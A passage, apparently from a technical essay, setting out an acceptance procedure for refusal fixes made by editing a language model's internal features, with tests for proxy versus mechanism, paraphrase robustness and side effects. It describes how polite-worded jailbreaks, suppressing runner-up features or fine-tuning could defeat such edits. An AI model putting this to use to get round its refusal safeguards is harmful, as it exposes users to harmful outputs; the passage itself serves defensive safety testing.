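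An activation edit doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone who can switch it off immediately gets the original behaviour back. Keeping the edit in place during fine-tuning tests whether fine-tuning can restore that behaviour despite the edit. An edit to a late refusal feature seems especially vulnerable, because the computation that produces the harmful answer remains intact. The refusal studies above tested new prompts but not later training, so they don't show whether editing the mechanism would make the fix more resistant to it.

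### An acceptance procedure

Each of the following tests can reveal a different fault in a proposed fix. The engineer should set the passing scores beforehand and test on prompts that weren't used to choose the features or edit strengths.

1. Compare the fix with a dense edit of equal benefit. Adjust both until they refuse the same share of harmful prompts, then run all the later tests on both. Matching the benefit matters because the winner can depend on strength, as with CAS-BiPO, whose dense edit was the better jailbreak defence at full strength and the worse one at half strength. A system prompt belongs in the comparison too, since in Phi-3 Mini it stopped slightly more multi-turn attacks than clamping did, with almost no loss of accuracy. If the dense edit does equally well on the later tests, the sparse edit's success is no evidence that its few features are the mechanism.

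2. Test on prompts where mechanism and proxy come apart. For refusals, these should cover every combination of intent and vocabulary, as well as harmful and harmless requests inside jailbreak templates. Score each group separately, because the biography classifier's overall accuracy of 62% concealed a group with 24%. If the model refuses harmless requests with alarming words and answers polite harmful ones, the edit is acting on vocabulary. If refusals rise about equally everywhere, it is probably acting on refusal in general. If only disguised harmful requests get through, the fitting data probably lacked them.

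3. Paraphrase the prompts. Write several versions of each request, including translations and much longer or shorter versions, and count how often the model's decision changes compared with the unedited model. If the fix fails, keep the same features and refit only their strengths on some of the paraphrases. Success on the remaining paraphrases would mean that the features were suitable and the strengths too specific, as in Zhang's multiple-choice edits. If refitting doesn't help, the features themselves probably depend on the wording.

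4. Refit on resampled data. Leave out a whole source or type of attack each time, because a random split would put near-copies of the same prompt on both sides. If the selected features change but every version of the edit passes the separation test, the features may be interchangeable, and the engineer should report them as a group. If some versions fail that test, the original choice was partly luck. If the same features return every time, that makes sampling noise an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out a stable proxy.

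5. Ablate the runner-up features, meaning those that the selection method nearly chose. Do this with the fix switched on. If the benefit disappears, the fix depends on those features, and an attack that suppresses them could defeat it. If the fix itself works by ablation and removing the runner-ups makes it much more effective, they were acting as backups. It also helps to edit the runner-up instead of the chosen feature. In Phi-3 Mini, clamping the runner-up to 12 raised refusals of harmful prompts from 58% to 79%, so the chosen feature was not the only way to produce refusals.

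6. Measure unrelated abilities, including knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and ordinary conversation. If they get worse, first reduce the strength. If the benefit disappears before the damage does, the direction is entangled with other functions. Steering an unrelated feature equally hard shows how much of the damage comes from the force of the edit. Another option is to apply the fix only when a separate classifier considers a prompt suspicious, but then the classifier needs the same tests.

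Passing these tests supports a claim about prompts like those tested. If an edit makes no errors on 300 independent prompts, its true error rate on such prompts is probably below 1%, at the 95% confidence level. This calculation doesn't hold if the prompts share components. Goyal and Daumé III tested 2,500 jailbreak prompts, made by combining 25 jailbreaks with 100 requests. Even if an edit had stopped all 2,500, the sample would include only 25 jailbreaks, so by the same calculation up to about 11% of similar jailbreaks could still work.

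Such a calculation doesn't cover kinds of attack that nobody sampled. The over-refusal edits preserved most of the models' safety on plain harmful requests, and testing more of those requests would only have made the engineer more confident in the edits. The error can grow suddenly when the correlation between proxy and mechanism changes, as it did with x₃ in the three-variable regression.

### When a proxy edit is good enough

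Some engineers would say that a safety fix doesn't need to find the mechanism. Its purpose is to prevent harm, and if editing a proxy does that for as long as the model is in use, users lose nothing. Robustness can also be tested directly, whereas claims about mechanism often depend on assumptions that are hard to check.

A proxy edit can be the better choice. Suppose it makes a model refuse 99% of harmful requests with alarming words but none of the polite ones. Suppose also that a faithful edit, which has to be weaker to avoid side effects, makes the model refuse 95% of both kinds. If 2% of harmful requests are polite, the proxy edit stops 97% of all harmful requests and the faithful edit stops 95%. The proxy edit stops more requests as long as fewer than about 4% are polite.

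This argument is strongest when the inputs are predictable and nobody gains from changing them. The inputs to an internal tool that processes standard forms might keep the same correlations for years. The argument is much weaker for jailbreaks, because attackers look for prompts on which the correlation fails. In the example, the faithful edit still stops 95% of jailbreaks when attackers ask politely, but the proxy edit stops none.

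An edit that targets the right mechanism can still fail on new prompts, because its strength may be wrong for them or a backup path may take over. But good evidence for the mechanism gives the engineer a reason to expect the fix to work on untested prompts. If the edit targets a proxy that is only correlated with the mechanism, the engineer has to assume that the correlation will continue.

An engineer who accepts a proxy edit can at least monitor whether its assumption still holds. For the vocabulary edit, people should regularly label a random sample of real requests for intent, including requests the model answered, and track what share of the harmful ones use plain words. In the example, the engineer should replace the edit before that share reaches 4%, or immediately if attackers start using plain words to get past it.
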